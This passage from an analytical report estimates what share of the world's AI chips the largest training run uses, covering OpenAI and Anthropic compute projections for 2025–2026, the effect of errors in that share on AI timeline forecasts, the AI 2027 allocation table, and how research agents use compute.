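The share may rise to 2–3% by the end of 2026, but only the first two lines of this estimate use new data, and both are projections.

| Chips counted | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operational AI chips | 16 million H100e | 42 million H100e | Growth of 2.6 times in a year |
| OpenAI's fleet | 1.74 million | 6 million | Forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts |
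| OpenAI's R&D | 0.87 million | 3 million | 50%, carried over from 2025 |
| One 100-day final run | 0.32 million | 1.1 million | 10%, carried over from 2024 |
| The run's share | 2.0% | 2.6% | |

The world total comes from applying the growth rate that Epoch AI found in 8-bit compute capacity over the past year. Growth at the 2025 rate would give 48 million H100e. Adding up quarterly sales, assuming they grow 2.5-fold a year and excluding the last quarter, gives 39 million.

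For OpenAI, Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. If all the added power went to chips as efficient as the GB200, the fleet would be 5.5 to 6.7 million H100e. OpenAI also plans to roughly triple its compute spending this year. Because each dollar now buys more computing, Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to grow about fourfold, which would mean a similar total of 7 million H100e.

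The rise from 2.0% to 2.6% comes entirely from OpenAI growing faster than the industry. If OpenAI also moved toward Anthropic's split, using 66% of its chips for R&D, the share would be 3.4%. Raising its largest run from 10% to 25% of R&D compute would alone bring the share to 6.5%. Outsiders can't observe either change, so the 2026 estimate is less certain than the 2025 estimate.

A run with 1.1 million H100e could perform about 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit precision and half that in 16-bit. The trend in training runs also implies 5.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026, whereas a year earlier the trend figure was between the 8-bit and 16-bit results. On these estimates, OpenAI's fleet grows less than fourfold a year, while the trend is for training compute to grow fivefold. To keep up with the trend much longer, OpenAI would have to use a larger share of its chips for its largest run, train for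 longer or get more out of each chip.

The run would just about fit at one site. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that Abilene would have 1.0 million H100e in November, though other large sites have since fallen behind their projections. Colossus 2 is bigger, but OpenAI doesn't use it.

OpenAI may also no longer be the right developer to start from. The same outside forecasts put Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. Its second-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure was four times that of a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026). If Anthropic has about as much power as OpenAI and still uses a larger share of it for research, it could have more R&D compute, even though some of its chips are less efficient.

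Separate forecasts for 2027 suggest a share in the same range. AI 2027's compute forecast projected that the world would have 100 million H100e by December 2027. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run around that time could use 2.5 million, or 2.5% of the total. AI 2027 also projected that the largest developers would reach 15% to 20% of the world's compute. If a developer of that size still used half of a year's compute for R&D and a tenth of that for its largest run, a 100-day run would occupy 2.7% to 3.7% of the world's compute while it lasted.

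## How does the share change a timeline forecast?

A wrong share moves a forecast date by months or a few years, but it doesn't change how fast training compute grows. Only a rising or falling share can do that:

largest run = share × world's operational compute

Suppose the world's 16 million operational H100e triple in a year. A run that uses 2% of them grows from 0.32 million to 0.96 million H100e. If the true share is 4%, the run grows from 0.64 million to 1.92 million. The run triples in both cases. But if the share also rises by a third during the year, the run grows by a factor of 4 (3 × 1.33).

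### From errors to dates

An error in the share delays or advances a date by the time that growth takes to make up the difference:

shift in years = log(error factor) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

| Error in the share | Compute grows 5× a year | 4× a year | 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 5 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Factor of 4 | 10 months | 12 months | 18 months |
| Factor of 50 | 2.4 years | 2.8 years | 4.3 years |

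OpenAI's largest training run at the end of 2025 used an estimated 2% of the world's operational compute, with a 90% interval of 0.8% to 6%. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, that uncertainty shifts a timeline forecast by seven or eight months in either direction. Using 100% instead of 2% would overstate the run's compute fiftyfold.

This example uses an illustrative threshold of 10²⁹ FLOP for a single training run. All the chips running at the end of 2025 could perform 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, so a forecaster who counted every chip would have expected a run to reach the threshold by about March 2026. If the forecaster instead started from the 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP that OpenAI could plausibly have put into one run, and assumed fivefold growth per year, the date would move to the summer of 2028.

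Many forecasts avoid this error because they extend the trend from known training runs without using the share. The share matters when a forecaster estimates supply from chips or power and compares it with an absolute threshold. Even then, the threshold is often the larger source of error. If the threshold could be wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date could be wrong by more than four years.

Better algorithms make errors in the share matter less, because they let developers reach the same performance with less compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that this has been equivalent to multiplying training compute by 3.5 every year, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37. Combined with fivefold annual growth in actual compute, the 3.5 estimate means effective compute grows 17.5-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold error in the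 share moves a forecast date by six months, and a fiftyfold error moves it by 16 months.

### Do training runs grow faster than the supply of chips?

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | 2.5× | Since 2024 | Peak speed of the chips sold each quarter |
| All chips | 3.3× | Since 2022 | Peak speed of the total stock |
| All chips | 2.6× | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | Peak speed of the total stock |
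| OpenAI's fleet | About 4× | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | H100e, estimated from power |
| Frontier training runs | 5× (4× to 6×) | Since 2020 | Total FLOP per run |

The first three rows are more consistent than they look. Epoch AI found that quarterly additions grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, before slowing to 2.5-fold. The surge made each quarter's sales large compared with the older stock, so the stock kept growing faster than sales did. The figure of 3.3, from *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* by Epoch AI's Luke Emberson, covers the surge. As the surge's effect fades, growth in the stock should approach growth in sales. Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and the apparent slowdown may only reflect buyers moving between two generations of Nvidia chips.

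The estimates for GPT-4.5 in mid-2024, Grok 4 in early 2025 and OpenAI at the end of 2025 are all near 2% of operational chips. But the largest run's share of the world's compute should double every year if training runs grow fivefold a year while the stock of compute grows 2.5-fold.

Longer runs could explain much of the difference. According to Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, Epoch AI found that each year since 2018, frontier training runs have used 1.7 times as many chips, the chips have been 1.4 times as fast, and the runs have lasted 1.5 times as long. More and faster chips together give 2.4-fold annual growth, close to the recent growth in the world's supply. A run can therefore use the same share of the world's chips, but for longer. The three factors multiply to only 3.6, which leaves part of the fivefold trend unexplained. Some of the rest may come from the one-time switch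 to 8-bit arithmetic.

Training runs can't keep getting longer at that rate. A 100-day run would grow to 225 days after two years and to most of a year after three. If run length stopped growing and nothing else made up the difference, fivefold annual growth would fall to about 3.3-fold, and a hundredfold increase would take 3.8 years instead of 2.9.

The largest training runs may also have fallen behind the fivefold trend unnoticed, because Epoch AI has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025.

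### How long can the share rise?

A developer can grow faster than the industry only by taking a larger part of it. In Epoch AI's illustration, the two largest developers together have 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their fleets every year, while the world's stock triples:

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

They reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. They would have all the chips after 5.6 years, although other users would presumably pay enough to keep some.

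The starting point is realistic, since OpenAI and Anthropic had about 18% of operational compute at the end of 2025. The growth rates matter more. If the total stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, as recent sales suggest it eventually will, the two companies' share reaches 40% in a year and a half and 80% in three years. But OpenAI may slow down too. It expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and to reach 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, its power capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold a year. With more efficient chips, its computing capacity would grow perhaps 3.3-fold a year.

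Rivals' growth also limits how much any one developer can increase its share. The five leading developers had 38% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025. If each quadrupled its compute every year while the world's stock tripled, together they would need all of it by the spring of 2029.

A single training run faces the same limit. If training compute grew fivefold a year while the world's chip capacity grew 2.5-fold and runs got no longer, the run's share of that capacity would have to double every year. Starting from 2% at the end of 2025, it would reach 16% at the end of 2028 and 64% at the end of 2030. Raising the share from 2% to 20% increases training compute tenfold, equal to 1.4 years of growth at the current rate, but a developer can do this only once. If the share then stopped rising, the next hundredfold increase in training compute would take five years instead of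 2.9.

Total production could speed up instead. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have used up their headroom, they could grow fourfold a year only if capital spending more than doubled annually, even with cheaper computing. Spending would start from about $1 trillion in 2027, and Epoch AI thinks that pace would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Spending has recently grown that fast. Five large technology companies spent $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. Another year of such growth would bring their spending to about $2 trillion a year. But four of the five already have capital spending above their operating cash flow, so they need outside money to continue. Analysts expect spending of well over $1 trillion in 2027, compared with an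 annual rate of $920 billion in the third quarter.

Slower growth wouldn't stop progress. Even with flat spending, companies would keep adding chips to the existing stock for years, and newer chips would be faster.

### What a compute slowdown would do

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much a slowdown would delay AI capabilities. They measured capabilities by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a person would take to do the software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

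In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Developers improve algorithms by running experiments, and new ideas may get harder to find as algorithms improve. If a developer splits its R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, the model gives a simple result:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of R&D compute

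These growth rates are logarithmic, so slowing from fourfold to twofold growth a year halves the rate. The forecast depends on how fast R&D compute grows rather than on its level, so a constant error in the share has no effect. A slowdown in growth has a large effect. If OpenAI's R&D compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, a seven-month doubling time would lengthen to nearly 11 months.

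OpenAI's own spending plans imply slower growth from about 2028. With that slowdown in the model, agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

The evidence for this proportional relationship is thin. Within two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, time horizon rose with training compute roughly as the model predicts, but it leveled off somewhat for the largest models. If that leveling is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week time horizon, for example, would arrive seven years late instead of two.

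A developer could soften a slowdown by giving more of its R&D compute to final training runs. Raising that share from 10% to 20% doubles training compute and cuts the compute left for other R&D by a ninth. By the researchers' estimate of how much experiments help, that cut makes algorithms about 11% less efficient, so the net gain is a factor of 1.8. At 17.5-fold growth a year, that equals two and a half months of growth.

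### The allocation in AI 2027

AI 2027 projects how a leading developer would divide its compute, with large changes during 2027 as AI systems take over research. Its compute forecast calls this part "a best guess not an informed forecast".

| Use | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 5% | 6% | 35% |
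| Research automation | 1% | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The forecast, published in April 2025, has held up well on total supply. It put the world stock at 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and chipmakers had sold 20 million by Epoch AI's count. It put the leading developer's average use that year at 1 million, and OpenAI used about 0.9 million. Its share for serving customers was also reasonable, since OpenAI and Anthropic have spent roughly a quarter to a half of their compute budgets on that.

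The division of research compute looks much less accurate. The 2024 column in AI 2027 shows ten times as much compute for training runs as for experiments, whereas Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI used most of its compute that year for experiments. Part of the difference is in definitions, since a large run that fails or never leads to a release could count as training in AI 2027 and as an experiment in Epoch AI's estimate.

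The share affects projected dates through the size of training runs and how much the experiment budget can grow. AI 2027 has a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP finishing in February 2026. That is about five times what OpenAI could have done in 100 days with a tenth of a year's R&D compute, at the same 16-bit precision, so at fivefold annual growth the scenario is one year ahead. The scenario also raises experiments from 6% of compute to 35%, which multiplies the experiment budget by almost six, in addition to any gain from a larger fleet. If OpenAI already uses about 45% of its chips for research other than final runs, reallocation could only slightly more than double that share.

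Allocations can also change quickly. OpenAI restricted work on its GPT-6 Astra model on August 7, 2026, and within a week cut the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class by 59%. Increases for other models offset about 85% of the reduction, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026).

### When inference is research

Leaving out the chips that serve customers makes sense only if running a trained model adds nothing to research. If AI agents can do researchers' work, a developer could switch those chips from serving customers to running research agents. Agents don't need a fast network between campuses, and chips designed only for inference can run them. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, the world's capacity to run agents is also growing faster than peak compute, though Epoch AI expects that growth to slow. Inference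 capacity per chip rose eightfold from Nvidia's H200 to its GB300, but it should rise only about 2.2-fold with the next generation.

OpenAI's researchers already use a lot of this labor. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* fits trends with changing growth rates to the company's data on agent use, valued at customer prices. The median researcher used over $600 worth a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 worth in October. At the 90th percentile, the October figure was $23,000, according to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*. Some of the increase could reflect more expensive models rather than more work, but agents' running time has also grown. For every day of human work in the research organization, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days in mid-August and 5.7 at a later date, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46%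 коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

Agents still take up a small part of OpenAI's compute. If half of its researchers use at least $2,400 of agent compute a day and a tenth use at least $23,000, the average is at least $3,300 per researcher. For every 1,000 researchers, that is $3.3 million a day, or 2.4% of a $50 billion annual compute budget. These figures use list prices, and OpenAI's actual cost is presumably lower. The 2.4% share is in the same range as the 4% that AI 2027 assigned to research automation for 2026. If agent use kept doubling every month, it would exceed the whole budget within six months, so growth has to slow soon or agents have to get much cheaper to run.

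The usual reply to the objection is that experiments will remain the bottleneck, because agents can propose and program more of them but each one still needs chips. AI 2027 keeps research automation at 6% for this reason, even in late 2027, when its AI systems are better than any human researcher. OpenAI also says that compute limits progress, and that this limit may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. Its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but they also had more compute than before, so the increase may not be due to agents.

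How much compute should go to agents depends on how well they can substitute for experiments. A common formula in economics is:

research output = E¹⁻ᵃ × Lᵃ

Here E is experiment compute, L is research labor, and a is the weight of labor. If agents did all the labor, a developer would maximize output by giving them a fraction a of the compute it divides between agents and experiments. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.67 for a at OpenAI, so agents would get two-thirds. In AI 2027's figures for late 2027, agents get 6 parts out of 41, or 15%.

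A survey of 101 research staff at OpenAI suggests a value in between. It asked how much of their team's compute, and separately how many of its people, they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the compute and 40% of the people. If those losses hurt equally, labor has a weight of 0.41. The questions were hypothetical, and three months is too short for a team to reorganize its work.

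The formula may also overstate what agents can contribute, because it allows unlimited labor to make up for scarce experiments. Philip Trammell, Epoch AI's head of economics, argues that researchers can divide and recombine only so much work at once. He argues that standard growth models miss this limit, which could delay or even prevent runaway progress (summarized in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

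Current agents are also far from replacing researchers. At OpenAI, they succeeded without help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates from the company's data that they succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. Staff who worked on OpenAI's newest models said most of the main ideas came from people.

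The evidence from Anthropic is harder to interpret. METR estimated that an internal index of the company's model capabilities rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably caused most of the acceleration. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, however, find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of it.

For now, the bottleneck reply seems stronger, and excluding customers' chips should cause only a modest error. R&D compute already includes the agents that a developer's own researchers use, and moving every chip from customers to research would equal at most about six months of growth.

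But that estimate assumes a steady growth rate, and better agents could raise it. Suppose they doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms contributed a factor of 12 a year instead of 3.5. With fivefold annual growth in training compute, a hundredfold increase in the combined effect of compute and algorithms would take 13 months instead of 19. A fourfold error in the share would shift the forecast by about the same six months. For a ten-thousandfold increase, the effect of faster algorithmic progress would double, but the effect of an error in the share would stay the same.
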